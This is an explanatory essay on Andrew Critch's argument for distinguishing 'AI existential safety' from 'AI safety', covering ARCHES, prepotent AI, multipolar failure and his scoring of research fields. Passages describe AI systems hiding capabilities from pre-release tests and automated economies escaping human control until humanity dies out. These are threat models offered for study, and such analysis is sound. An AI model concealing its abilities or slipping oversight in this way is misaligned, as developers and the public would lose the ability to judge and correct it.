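# "AI existential safety" and "AI safety": Andrew Critch's case for two separate terms

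## What "AI safety" and "AI existential safety" each mean

AI existential safety is the goal of preventing artificial intelligence (AI) from causing human extinction or, in a wider definition, any harm of comparable moral weight. AI safety is the broader goal of getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size, from a car crash to human extinction. People who worry about extinction have often used "AI safety" for both. In 2020 Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued for separating the terms, so that "AI safety" would keep its everyday meaning and the prevention of extinction would have its own name.

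Critch made the case in two texts. In one of them, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), he and David Krueger went through twenty-nine directions of technical AI research, including transparency, preference learning and methods for shutting systems down, and explained how each might help or hurt humanity's chances of survival. They wrote for AI researchers who already took the possibility of human extinction seriously, and did not try to show that it was likely. They knew of no technical research agenda that discussed this possibility explicitly and at length. They left out some dangers, including weapons that people might develop with an AI system's help.

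The second text is Critch's November 2020 forum post, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He first defines the terms, then scores ten existing research fields for their usefulness to human survival.

### Which outcomes count as existential

The vocabulary goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An essay for the research group Convergence Analysis compares this definition with Bostrom's 2012 revision and with the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 version, which defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Under all these definitions, people can live through an existential catastrophe. One of Ord's examples is a civilisation that irrevocably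 gives up further technological progress. Ord likens this to parents choosing not to educate their child, because nobody suffers at the time but the damage may be permanent.

Critch and Krueger use "existential" to cover only extinction, and give their reasons as "relative concreteness, and agreeability". Computer scientists can discuss a problem with more focus when it concerns a definite outcome that nearly everyone wants to avoid. Deciding how disappointing a future must be to count as a catastrophe would take a long argument, which Critch and Krueger wanted to keep out of a technical report. They also expected few readers to mind the omission of such futures, since lost potential does not naturally fall under "existential". The forum post *existential risk is badly named* makes the same point about the word. Convergence Analysis instead recommends keeping Bostrom's broad sense and saying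 "extinction risk" when extinction is the subject.

By November Critch was defining AI existential safety as keeping AI technology from posing risks "comparable to or greater than human extinction in terms of their moral significance". Critch called this definition a bit more general than the earlier one and fairly consistent with Bostrom's usage.

The extinction-only definition is easier to agree on, because people who disagree about what makes a future good can usually still agree on whether any humans are left. It also avoids the idea of "potential", which is hard to define. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, found it "not completely clear" what the notion of existential catastrophe amounts to, and treated it as an open question whether a definition should refer to lost potential or to lost expected value. But the extinction-only definition leaves out futures that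 many people would consider as bad as extinction, such as permanent and inescapable suffering. The November definition includes them, but applying it means judging which harms are comparable, which reintroduces the disagreement about values.

Even the wider definition differs slightly from Bostrom's. It does not require permanence, so a vast but temporary catastrophe might qualify. It also concerns humanity, whereas Bostrom's concerns intelligent life originating on Earth. If machines replaced humans and built a flourishing civilisation, the outcome would still count as human extinction under Critch's definition, but might not count as a catastrophe under Bostrom's.

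Critch preferred the phrase "societal-scale risk" for the broader category of risks that includes extinction. According to the blog essay *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, which quotes at length from his 2020 interview on the Future of Life Institute podcast, he did not want people who work on very large harms to split over whether a given outcome is worse than extinction. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) later defined societal-scale harms as those that occur at the scale of an entire society, as distinct from harms to individuals, and added that harms to individuals and groups also qualify if they are widespread enough. Extinction is one such harm, and so is a much less severe event like the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the value of the US stock market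 within minutes.

### AI safety, AI ethics and how they bear on survival

Critch defines AI safety as "getting AI systems to avoid risks" of any scale, which covers self-driving cars as well as superintelligent machines. Existential safety is "an extreme special case" with its own challenges. In the podcast interview, Critch added that people usually use "safety" to mean preventing something acute, an event at a particular place and time. A car crash is such an event, but many ways of ruining the Earth are not, because they would take years and look sudden only on a geological timescale.

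The November post uses "AI ethics" to mean the principles that AI developers and systems should follow. Which principles those are is open to dispute, since many people and institutions want their own values to prevail. Critch and Krueger give fairness, accountability and transparency as examples, and observe that researchers tend not to classify such problems as safety problems because they often pose no direct threat to anyone's body or property. In the interview, Critch described ethics more practically, as providing principles that let many agents work together without spoiling things for one another.

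A short section of ARCHES connects present-day AI safety and present-day AI ethics to human survival, and its first figure summarises the connection. The diagram has three nodes, one for each field and one for existential safety. Some work in each field contributes to existential safety.

In June 2020, Critch and Krueger wrote that AI systems deployed at the time posed no existential risk because they were too limited in capability and scope of application. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues judged in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that current systems still lacked the capabilities for a full loss of human control but were improving in relevant areas. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, reported a September 2026 warning from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take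 over the internet within six months to a year unless companies devoted more time to safeguards.

Whether present-day safety work helps with existential safety depends on whether its techniques generalise to far more capable systems. A method that stops today's cars from hitting people might help to protect everyone if it generalises. If it doesn't, it can do harm because people go on trusting it, which Critch and Krueger call "a false sense of security". Tests of what a system can do are a plausible example. They may be reliable for systems that cannot hide their abilities, but mislead developers about a system that can work out which abilities would make them refuse to release it, and hide those. Critch and Krueger discuss such concealment later in the report, as a reason developers might deploy something far more powerful than they think.

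Ethics is connected to existential safety through governance. Badly or unjustly run human institutions already endanger public safety, and an AI technology with global reach could do so on a larger scale if it were governed the same way. The question of who is accountable for an algorithm might concern a refused loan today, but it could then affect human survival.

The November post treats existential safety as part of AI safety, while the figure shows the two as separate. The word "present-day" explains most of the difference. The figure compares the safety problems of 2020 with a problem that Critch and Krueger expected from later systems, while the post defines AI safety for systems of every period. Avoiding extinction is a case of avoiding risk, so it falls under AI safety in the general sense, whether or not engineers' current work on cars will help with it.

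### Prepotent AI

To say which systems could threaten survival, Critch and Krueger introduced the term "prepotent AI". A system or technology is prepotent if its deployment would meet two conditions:

- Its effects on the Earth would be at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the planet so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- No group of humans then alive could stop or reverse those effects, even if every member suddenly agreed to try. Changing the direction of the effects does not count as stopping them.

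On a web page about the report, Critch describes the second condition more loosely, as being impossible or very difficult to "turn off" through coordinated human effort.

A system can be prepotent without being smarter than people at everything. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley group where Critch was a research scientist, described prepotence as weaker than superintelligence and likely to arrive earlier when it announced the report (CHAI 2020). Critch and Krueger name three capabilities, any one of which might make a system prepotent. It might outdo the world's scientists and engineers at independent research. It might copy itself and consume resources too fast for anyone to intervene, much as a virus can kill an animal without being more intelligent than the animal. Or it might be good enough at social manipulation to persuade nations to hand over control of their resources.

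Prepotence alone does not mean extinction, because people might still be able to steer a change that they could not stop. Critch and Krueger reserve "misaligned prepotent AI" for systems whose deployment would create conditions in which the human species cannot survive, and they note that a system can become misaligned after its release. They expect many prepotent systems to be misaligned because of what they call the human fragility argument. Humans need a narrow range of temperature, air pressure and radiation, along with oxygen, liquid water and complex food, while machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would eventually violate one of those human requirements if they kept compounding, so an arbitrary prepotent system would probably be fatal to humanity.

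The word "arbitrary" is the weak point, because nobody builds AI systems at random, and developers trying to keep people alive would presumably do better than chance. Critch and Krueger accept this. They say the odds depend on how much coordinated effort goes into safety, but they decline to estimate how much would be enough.

### Hard cases

A self-driving car that kills a pedestrian is a failure of AI safety but not of AI existential safety. Critch still saw a similarity between the two problems, and in the podcast interview he described existential safety as making sure that "humanity doesn't crash". Both problems involve keeping a system that changes over time within a certain set of states. The car must stay on the road and not overheat, and humans must continue to exist.

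The definitions differ on permanent stagnation. Suppose AI helps lock civilisation into its present condition forever, but nobody dies as a result. Bostrom and Ord would call this an existential catastrophe if enough of civilisation's potential were lost. Critch and Krueger explicitly exclude it. Under the November definition, it counts if the loss is morally comparable to extinction, so two people who agree on every fact could still disagree about whether it qualifies.

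Critch and Krueger recognise that an AI system could lead people towards extinction even though they keep the power to avoid it right to the end and never use it. They concede that this case may be very important but set it aside, partly because the fragility argument suggests that a prepotent system would probably leave no such way out. They warn that in places "human extinction" should be read as involuntary extinction. The November definition has no such restriction, which seems better, because failing to act together is one of the more believable ways for a species to die out, and the species is just as extinct if it could have prevented it.

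Critch and Krueger leave open whether replacing all biological humans with digital copies of human minds would count as extinction, because they think the answer probably makes little difference to current research. The question does show a limit to the agreement they hoped for. People can accept a definition based on extinction without agreeing on which futures are good, but they still have to agree on who counts as human. Definitions based on value instead require a judgment about which futures are good. Ord, as quoted by Convergence Analysis, lists among possible catastrophes a world in which people deliberately replace themselves with something much less valuable, such as machines that cannot feel. On that view, whether replacing humans with digital copies would be a catastrophe depends on how valuable the copies' lives would be.

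The last case is an automated economy that slowly makes the Earth uninhabitable. Critch and Krueger imagine autonomous corporations that begin in finance or manufacturing and spread into mining, oil and forestry, until together they can sustain and expand an economy without people. Humans then have nothing the corporations need, so they lose their bargaining power. Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of automated decision-making units, so the whole economy can be a prepotent AI system even if no single machine in it is, and even though nobody in particular built it.

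Critch and Russell tell the story in more detail. Companies automate their management because those that refuse cannot match their rivals' prices. Living standards rise at first, but the automated firms trade increasingly with one another, auditors can no longer follow what they do, and eventually farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen begin to run out. If this kills humanity, the outcome meets both of Critch's definitions and, unless a worthy successor survives, Bostrom's. It is less clear whether the economy was prepotent. Critch and Russell write that people find themselves unable to stop the companies, but also that a shutdown remains possible in the best case, though it would bring decades of hardship and perhaps famine. If a united humanity could still have shut the companies down, the story is one of the preventable extinctions that ARCHES set aside.

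Such an economy might also not kill anyone. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including Krueger, argue that a permanent loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state would itself be an existential catastrophe. They include a version in which people live no worse than they do now but can no longer direct resources towards ends they choose. That is close to Bostrom's sense of "existential" but well outside the extinction-only test that Krueger had helped to write five years earlier. The likelihood of the slow route is disputed, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms behind such gradual scenarios, including this one. But slowness alone doesn't change the classification, because an economy that took a century to use up the oxygen would still cause human extinction.

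## Why Critch wanted two separate terms

### How "AI safety" became a euphemism

In his 2020 interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast*, Critch dated the problem to 2015 and 2016, when two research agendas made safety a normal subject for AI researchers: *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, by Stuart Russell and others, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and others. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* deals with accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Its five problems include preventing damaging side effects and keeping a system reliable in conditions that differ from its training. As Critch and Krueger note, neither agenda discusses existential risk directly, although Russell's group gave some thought to people losing control of AI systems.

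Critch considered this a huge accomplishment, because before 2018 it had been hard to talk about negative outcomes at all. ARCHES helps explain why. Computer scientists did not customarily write about the harm their work might do. Critch and Krueger quote a 2018 appeal by the ACM Future of Computing Academy, a group within the main professional society for computing, which compared this silence to doctors publishing the benefits of a treatment and ignoring its side effects. Extinction was harder to raise than other harms because science fiction had first popularized the idea and journalists still relied on those stories, which put some academics off.

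So people who worried about extinction talked about "AI safety" instead. In the interview, as quoted in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, Critch calls this "a euphemism for preventing human extinction risk" and adds that he is not sure it was a mistake. But by 2020 he thought it had become a real problem. He had repeatedly heard people say that self-driving car navigation "is not really AI safety", and he objected that if anything counts as AI safety, keeping AI-driven cars from crashing does.

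"AI safety" worked as a euphemism because two groups understood it differently. Researchers who disliked talk of extinction could take it to mean a branch of engineering, while people who feared it knew their friends meant preventing extinction. The trouble Critch describes began when some people in the second group took this private meaning for the real one and started correcting everyone else's use of the term.

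### Euphemism, dilution or drift

Krueger, Critch's co-author on ARCHES, later gave a slightly different account. Krueger (2026) writes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern look legitimate, by broadening it to include things like stopping self-driving cars from crashing. This partly worked, but it also brought in people who didn't see themselves as working on extinction. When Krueger joined the UK government's AI safety institute as a founding research director, the other research director, Yarin Gal, identified as an AI safety researcher but not as an AI existential safety researcher. Krueger says "AI existential safety" became popular as a way to fight this "dilution".

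Both accounts describe the same small community choosing a respectable phrase for tactical reasons, a choice that later caused it problems. They differ over what the phrase originally meant. "Dilution" implies that "AI safety" first meant preventing extinction. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) gives this some support. It says that definitions centred on catastrophe are as old as the phrase itself, and cites the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early organisation in the field, which justified AI safety research by the danger that powerful systems would acquire incentives in catastrophic conflict with human wishes. But only a few specialists used the phrase this way. For everyone else, "safety" already had an ordinary meaning that included things like a car braking in time.

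A third version of the argument is that the meaning of "AI safety" has drifted. According to the forum question *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?*, the term "has come to mean" general ethical and security concerns, so anyone who means existential risk needs another term. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) trace a similar widening of "safety", which now includes mental wellbeing, for example. They find both benefits and costs in this widening and decline to say whether it is progress.

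Critch's texts don't show him complaining that the meaning of "AI safety" had drifted. When Critch and Krueger discuss *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, they agree with Amodei's group that researchers can study accidents without bringing up extreme scenarios. They write that the term "should encompass research on any safety issue arising from the use of AI" systems, however small or large the impact, so they weren't trying to reclaim it for extinction risk. Critch's post does mention "definition-drift", but only in connection with "AI alignment", whose narrow technical meaning he expected to be fairly resistant to it.

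"Euphemism" is therefore the best description of Critch's complaint. "Dilution" is a fair description of how the change felt from inside the community, but it leads to a different remedy. Someone who thinks that outsiders have watered down a term may want them to stop using it, whereas Critch wanted the insiders to stop.

### Whether either name can last

Critch's November post gives three reasons not to treat "AI safety" as a synonym for "AI existential safety":

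1. The synonym will have little staying power as AI safety research becomes more popular.
2. Existential safety deserves direct attention, which it won't get if people confuse it with the safety of self-driving cars.
3. AI safety in general deserves attention as a widely shared principle around which people can form alliances and exchange ideas.

Critch's claim about staying power is a forecast, and he supports it mainly by linking to a dictionary. Newcomers understand "safety" in its ordinary sense. A community can keep a private meaning while most people who use the phrase are members, but a growing field soon has more newcomers than established members.

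The forum post *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (2022) uses "safe" in a sense so far from the ordinary one that no outsider would guess it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities. The post counts an AGI as "safe" if releasing it is at most 50% likely to kill over a billion people. The rationale is that anyone who could get the risk that low, for a system powerful enough to matter, would probably have solved most of the problem and could easily lower the risk further.

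The same post also contains an objection to the word "safety" itself. It can suggest that a harmless but useless machine would be a success, or that nobody should ever take a risk, when the real aim is for the long-term future to go well. This objection applies to "existential safety" too. One commenter suggested "AGI x-safety", and another replied that adding "safety" still made the goal sound like merely preventing bad things, but preferred "existential safety" to "safety" alone. The objection has some force as a statement of what people should ultimately want, but it matters less for Critch's purpose because he was trying to name one danger rather than describe a good future.

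Other critics thought the new name too clumsy to survive. In a forum discussion of what to call the field, someone suggested that fields don't have three-word names, which would rule out "AI existential risk" and presumably "AI existential safety". Natural language processing, a thriving branch of AI, is a counterexample, though its practitioners usually call it NLP. Abbreviation is the more serious worry, because people easily shorten "AI existential safety" to "AI safety", which brings back the old confusion.

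In a later forum comment, Critch wrote that he had been pushing the terms "AI x-risk" and "AI x-safety" for about five years. The "x" keeps existential safety distinct from AI safety in general by adding only one letter, but people who haven't seen it before won't understand it. For them he suggested "large scale risk", which is easy to understand but doesn't refer specifically to existential danger.

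"AI safety" could be a poor name for preventing extinction even if "AI existential safety" fails to replace it.

Some people preferred "AGI safety" as a compromise. Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss its use by Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, and take it to be another name for the field that others call AI safety, motivated by concern about catastrophe. The term appeals because a failure of AGI might be so large that nobody would need to specify which failures they meant. But Critch was interested in how large the harm was, and "AGI safety" specifies only the kind of machine. An AGI might cause a disaster that killed millions but left most of humanity alive, and a prepotent system, as Critch and Krueger describe it, need not be an AGI.

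### Talking about extinction directly

The scores in Critch's post illustrate the harm that confusing safety with existential safety might do. Out-of-distribution robustness is the study of how to keep a system working when its surroundings change, for instance between training and release. It is plainly part of AI safety and closely matches one of the five concrete problems. In a table he describes as entirely subjective, Critch gave it one out of ten for helpfulness to existential safety. He expected companies to use progress in robustness mostly to release more AI products sooner, and he thought researchers in the area seldom reflected on how society is organised. He also expected the area to be little neglected by 2030, because companies can't sell anything unless their systems are reliable.

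A donor who wanted to prevent extinction and gave money to "AI safety" might end up paying for robustness research. Critch's score for this research may be too harsh, because a system that goes wrong in unfamiliar conditions could be very dangerous if it controlled something important. But the donor has to distinguish the two goals before asking whether the research serves both.

In his later comments, Critch also rejected "long-term AI safety", the phrase people had often used to mark the difference, because he didn't think existential risks were distant concerns that could be put off. Krueger similarly objects to the old contrast between short-term and long-term safety, which implied that the existential danger was distant. That contrast also grouped AI ethics with car safety, although the two fields were almost entirely separate.

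Critch criticized the euphemism more harshly in these comments. He called "AI safety" a "glomarization", after the official practice of neither confirming nor denying something, and counted it among "euphemistic / dog-whistley terms". A dog whistle is a message that only insiders are supposed to catch. Critch wanted to present existential safety as a goal that anyone could understand and support without belonging to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, or accepting longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. A commenter on *Long-termism vs existential risk* preferred to promote both "existential risk" and "longtermism" and see which ideas caught on. That approach might show which phrase is more persuasive, but it would not help people who accept the first idea and reject the second.

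ARCHES also lists dangers in speaking openly. Critch and Krueger treat impaired discussion as itself a source of existential risk, because people who can't talk sensibly about a threat will struggle to assess it or act on it. Too many false alarms could make the whole subject seem inflammatory. The subject could also become attached to a political party, as climate change has, and Critch and Krueger cite research arguing that climate scientists may understate risks for fear of seeming alarmist. It could also remind people of films. They quote the astronomer Martin Rees, who worried that a public used to Hollywood disasters might be hard to persuade that real ones could happen. Their last concern, that researchers might come to regard information about existential safety as too dangerous to share, has little to do with the choice of name.

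Someone could quote most of that list to defend the euphemism, since "safety" sounds less alarming than "extinction" and no one associates it with killer robots. But Critch and Krueger favour plain speech. They want to know whether AI researchers feel comfortable stating their honest views on the technology's effects, to each other and in public, and researchers who need a code word evidently do not. Critch and Krueger also recommend moving past science fiction to more careful analysis. That is reasonable advice for readers of a long technical report, but it helps less with a politician or journalist who hears the word "extinction" without the analysis.

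A broad name doesn't necessarily keep politics out either. Krueger writes that the Trump administration and technology interests have conflated "AI safety" with "wokeness" to dismiss concerns that include extinction. Krueger thinks early safety work on language models made this easier because racial and gender bias were among its main targets. If so, the breadth meant to make the term respectable also made it easier to attack.

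### What a shared name is good for

Critch's third reason is that the wide meaning of "AI safety" is worth keeping for its own sake. He accepts that uniting people under the term may seem useful for building a coalition, since almost everyone wants AI to be safe. But he opposes telling the coalition's members that it will or should always mean existential safety. An engineer who joins out of concern for car safety, and later learns that the others meant preventing human extinction, has reason to feel tricked. Under Critch's proposal, the engineer and the person worried about extinction can still work together on AI safety, and each knows the other's goal.

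The proposal has a disadvantage for people worried about extinction. While "AI safety" was ambiguous, they could benefit from the reputation of the whole field. Once their goal has a separate name, colleagues can decline it, as Gal apparently did. They would also be a small group. According to the literature review in Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, only a very small fraction of published work on AI safety dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested practical ways of reducing risks. But given those figures, it would be awkward to reserve "AI safety" for extinction alone, since that would mean telling most people who publish on AI safety that they work on something else.

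One argument for keeping the familiar word "safety" is that researchers who already think about systems that misbehave and cause harm can see extinction as an extreme case of the same problem. Critch's term "AI existential safety" keeps this advantage because it still includes the word.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini develop the case for a wide meaning much further, and use it to argue against a separate field for existential risk. They define AI safety as research aimed at preventing or reducing harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They admit that many researchers would agree with this definition if asked, but say that the same researchers often treat bias, misinformation and invasions of privacy as marginal in practice. Their method is conceptual engineering, which means asking which concept people should adopt, whatever they currently mean by the word. They think a good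 concept of AI safety should explain why typical AI safety research projects belong together, and that using it should help reduce harm.

Their explanatory argument is that restricting the definition of AI safety to future catastrophes would divide similar research arbitrarily. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and much of it applies to harms of any size. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. Under the restricted definition, two teams could run almost the same experiment, and only the team that mentioned future systems would count as doing AI safety.

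In their practical argument, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare ways of organising the research community. In one, funders and policymakers choose projects and experts by how much they can do to reduce harm from AI. In another, they consider only catastrophic harm from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the restricted community to do worse, because it would automatically exclude some useful projects and experts. They also fear that developers could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation now. They respond to the worry that a broad field would neglect extinction by saying that work on catastrophe would still come first if it had the most merit, though they suspect it doesn't.

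This supports the half of Critch's position that concerns "AI safety" and goes further, since Harding and Kirk-Giannini place much of what Critch calls AI ethics inside the field. They disagree with the other half. They say explicitly that their argument also counts against a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name, so calling it "AI existential safety" would not satisfy them. They want research on social harms and research on catastrophic harms to appear at the same venues, and they think AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

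The practical argument is weaker than it looks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that their preferred community ranks projects by how much harm they can be expected to prevent, so it unsurprisingly prevents more harm. A real community with a broad name might not rank projects so well. ARCHES quotes the extinction-risk researcher Jason Matheny, who gives several reasons for doubt. People are bad at estimating the chances of unprecedented events, policymakers may not plan far beyond the current administration, and a person who invests in preventing extinction sees no personal benefit from it. If these biases are real, a field that tried to judge every project on its merits could still give extinction too little attention, and a name that reminded people of the subject might correct for that.

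Critch's proposal was also more modest than the one Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject. He wanted a name for an objective that researchers in many fields could pursue without leaving those fields. In the same table where he gave robustness one point out of ten, he gave fairness in machine learning six and accountability eight. A funder who followed those scores would support much of the work on social harms that Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to make less marginal. Their worry would become more pressing if existential safety acquired its own conferences, funders and departments, because the people running them would have to decide who belonged.

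## Why Critch holds that alignment does not secure human survival

In his November 2020 post, Critch distinguishes existential safety from both AI safety and AI alignment. He attributes about half of his motivation for writing it to a concern that progress in alignment would not be enough to make advanced AI existentially safe.

### What alignment leaves out

Critch defines AI alignment as getting an AI system to do what a person or institution wants. Intent alignment means the system tries to do it, and impact alignment means it succeeds. A medical program that tries to cure a patient but recommends the wrong drug is aligned in intent but not in impact.

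The definition doesn't mention humanity as a whole, so a system could be fully aligned with an owner who doesn't mind poisoning a river. Critch's earliest example of the word in AI research is a 2002 paper by Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter about aligning an agent's values with its user's. As far as he knows, the paper had nothing to do with existential safety. Some people use "AI alignment" more broadly to mean making sure that AI technology in general develops in line with human values. Critch considers that goal important but would rather call it "humanitarian AI governance".

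Critch expected that using "alignment" as a synonym for "existential safety" would annoy both people who care about alignment and people who care about extinction, because each group tends to think its own subject is obviously the one to discuss. A bigger problem is that people who equate alignment with existential safety may not notice when a solution to alignment creates a new danger to survival.

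Most alignment research in 2020 dealt with what Critch calls single/single cases, with one human and one AI system. He was more worried about multi/multi cases, with many of each. "Alignment" is hard to define in those cases, so ARCHES uses the term "delegation" for people handing tasks over to AI systems. In his podcast interview, quoted in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, Critch imagines a society where AI systems make some people rich very quickly and others poor. It's debatable whether those systems are aligned with "the humans", since they are aligned with only some of them. But people could agree on whether AI had caused human extinction without settling that debate.

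### From one aligned system to many

Critch begins by arguing that companies have a strong commercial reason to solve single/single alignment, because they can't sell a very powerful AI system if nobody can get it to do what they want. In the same interview, he says that the day they have a powerful solution is "the day that it leaves the laboratory and rolls out into the economy".

The technology then spreads. Selling it brings in money and information about users, while a company that hoarded it would look antisocial and upset politicians. ARCHES adds that other people would want a share of control over such a system, and other institutions would want to copy it. Critch admits he could be wrong about this step and welcomes research on what to do if the technology doesn't spread.

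Once many aligned systems serve different people, each can harm everyone else. Critch compares this to pollution. A driver gets the benefit of a trip but everyone breathes the exhaust, so people keep driving even if they would all prefer cleaner air. A car that obeyed its driver better would not reduce the pollution. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. According to the Future of Life Institute's notes on the interview, Critch sees externalities among competing AI systems and their stakeholders as the most likely source of existential risk.

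Critch also expects widespread aligned AI to make society so fast and complicated that people can no longer follow what is happening or hold the economy to account. People could in principle agree to slow down, but he doubts that existing legal norms are good enough to manage such an economy.

Many alignment researchers see single/single alignment as a first step towards solving multi/multi problems. Critch agrees, but he worries about running out of time. AI researchers used to say it was too soon to think about alignment, and he thinks many alignment researchers are now making the same mistake about multi/multi problems.

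In March 2021, Critch published a follow-up to the November post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describing how humanity might die out, which the earlier post had not done. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the rest keep going, and it doesn't much matter who is in front. The follow-up tells three versions of a story in which automated companies use up what humans need to live. Companies automate their managers first in one version and their engineers first in another. In the third, banks automate too and governments demand better reports. Competition leads to the same end each time. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down particular systems or companies would not be enough, and he suggests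 reducing competitive pressure as well.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for his work on training AI from human feedback, objected that the companies in this story fail their shareholders, so their AI systems can't have been aligned with them. Critch answered by describing a board of directors that holds regular meetings with its automated chief executive to keep it aligned with the board. The meetings slow the company down, so the board gives them up to keep pace with its rivals. Every board wishes the others would stop giving up their meetings, but the boards never reach an agreement. Christiano thought a system that drifted away from its owners like this was a central example of misalignment.

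Part of this disagreement is about words, since both men accept that the systems stop serving their owners. But Critch wanted more researchers to study how companies and countries can bargain with each other, while Christiano thought it easier to make alignment so cheap that boards had little reason to give it up. In the same 2021 exchange, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more societies would gradually give up control of their AI until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world.

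### A million safe operations

Critch uses some arithmetic to show how much safety a society full of AI would need. He lists six kinds of event that might happen at least a million times, including a person delegating a task to an AI system, a company deploying a system somewhere new, and one AI system building or upgrading another. Suppose that any of these events could lead to extinction. If each has the same probability p of being safe, and the failures are independent, then the chance that all of them are safe is p multiplied by itself a million times. For that chance to be 55%:

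p = 0.55^(1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.9999994

So each event must be about 99.99994% safe, which allows roughly one failure in 1.7 million events. At 99.9999%, the chance that all million events are safe falls to 37%. At 99.99%, which would be impressive for most machines, the chance is practically zero.

The calculation is correct but depends heavily on the events being independent. If they all involve copies of one AI system, the copies may fail together. In the extreme case, where either every copy is safe or none is, 55% confidence in one is 55% confidence in all. Also, few delegated tasks could end the human species on their own. Critch gives a second version for harms that add up, such as pollution. To keep the total damage from a million events below 100 units, each must cause less than 0.0001 units on average. (His post says 0.00001, which is ten times stricter than necessary.) This version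 suits his argument better because it doesn't require any single event to be catastrophic.

It also raises the practical question of how anyone can know that an operation that was safe the first thousand times in a controlled setting will be safe a million times while the world changes. Critch calls this a special case of the problem studied in out-of-distribution robustness research. He gave that research one of his two lowest scores in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), though Christiano pointed out in the comments that answering such questions is basically its goal.

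### How Critch scored ten research fields

Critch scored each field on how helpful contributions to it would be for existential safety. He did not assume that only people concerned about extinction would use the results. The table's third column shows the simplest combination of humans and AI systems to which each field applies.

| Research field | What it studies | Humans/AI systems | Helpfulness out of 10 |
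|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keeping systems reliable when conditions change | Zero/single | 1 |
| Preference learning | Learning what people want | Single/single | 1 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several AI systems that interact | Zero/multi | 2 |
| Agent foundations | The theory of agents and their decisions | Zero/single | 3 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Avoiding unintended effects of a task | Single/single | 4 |
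| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | Single/single | 6 |
| Fairness | Making systems' decisions fair | Multi/single | 6 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for group decisions | Multi/single | 7 |
| Interpretability | Making systems' reasoning understandable | Single/single | 8 |
| Accountability | Holding people and institutions responsible for AI's effects | Multi/multi | 8 |

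Preference learning scores as low as robustness for a similar reason. Companies already want systems that understand their customers, and Critch expects them to use the results to release products sooner. He thinks the most likely use of preference learning is to model consumers just well enough to sell them things or get them to click on advertisements. He makes the same judgment about alignment research in general, which he believes leaves society less time to agree on treaties about AI.

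The scores depend on more than the number of people and systems involved. Multi-agent reinforcement learning scores only two because its most likely use is to help companies deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. Even teaching those machines to cooperate could backfire if they cooperated to exclude humans. Interpretability can involve just one person and one system, but it scores eight because rival companies or countries may find it easier to make agreements if they can see how each other's AI works. Agent foundations scores three for helpfulness, and other people could misuse its results, but it scores eight for educational value, the highest in the post, because it teaches researchers to question their assumptions.

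Critch argues for accountability by comparing technology companies with drug companies. Most companies may not knowingly develop a synthetic virus without authorisation, and authorised companies must follow safety rules and accept outside audits. He wrote in 2020 that virtually no public rules stopped a technology company from developing a dangerous algorithm in its own laboratory. Research on accountability won't create such rules, but Critch hoped that researchers who disliked opaque AI systems would come to dislike opaque AI companies too.

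Critch extended this view in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024). He argued that no area of technical research, including technical alignment and technical safety, is certain to help humanity regardless of how people apply it. In an interview for Foresight Institute's *Andrew Critch on How AI Learns from Culture (and Why It Matters)*, he said the most important question about AGI is what people will do with it.

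### Governance demands

Critch thinks technical research can help humanity survive mainly by preparing for governance demands, which are social and political pressures for AI to have, or avoid, some effect on society. Examples are "AI technology should be fair" and "AI technology should not lead to human extinction". He wants researchers to anticipate the demands of the next 10 to 30 years and start working out how to meet them.

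This could matter because lawmakers are unlikely to require something that looks technically impossible. Companies can say that nobody could comply if the necessary methods are ten years away, but that excuse is much harder to believe once the methods exist. Critch calls making a demand feasible "legitimizing" it, and he insists that researchers should not exaggerate how complete their solutions are.

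Koen Holtman, who had worked for a maker of medical equipment, doubted that a lack of technology was holding back oversight of AI companies. Medical equipment makers must document how they develop and test their products, and regulators can audit the records and keep a product off the market. Holtman thought governments could apply the same rules to powerful AI without any new research. That seems right for rules about how companies work, but less convincing for rules about what an AI system may do, because complete records might still not reveal how an opaque system will behave.

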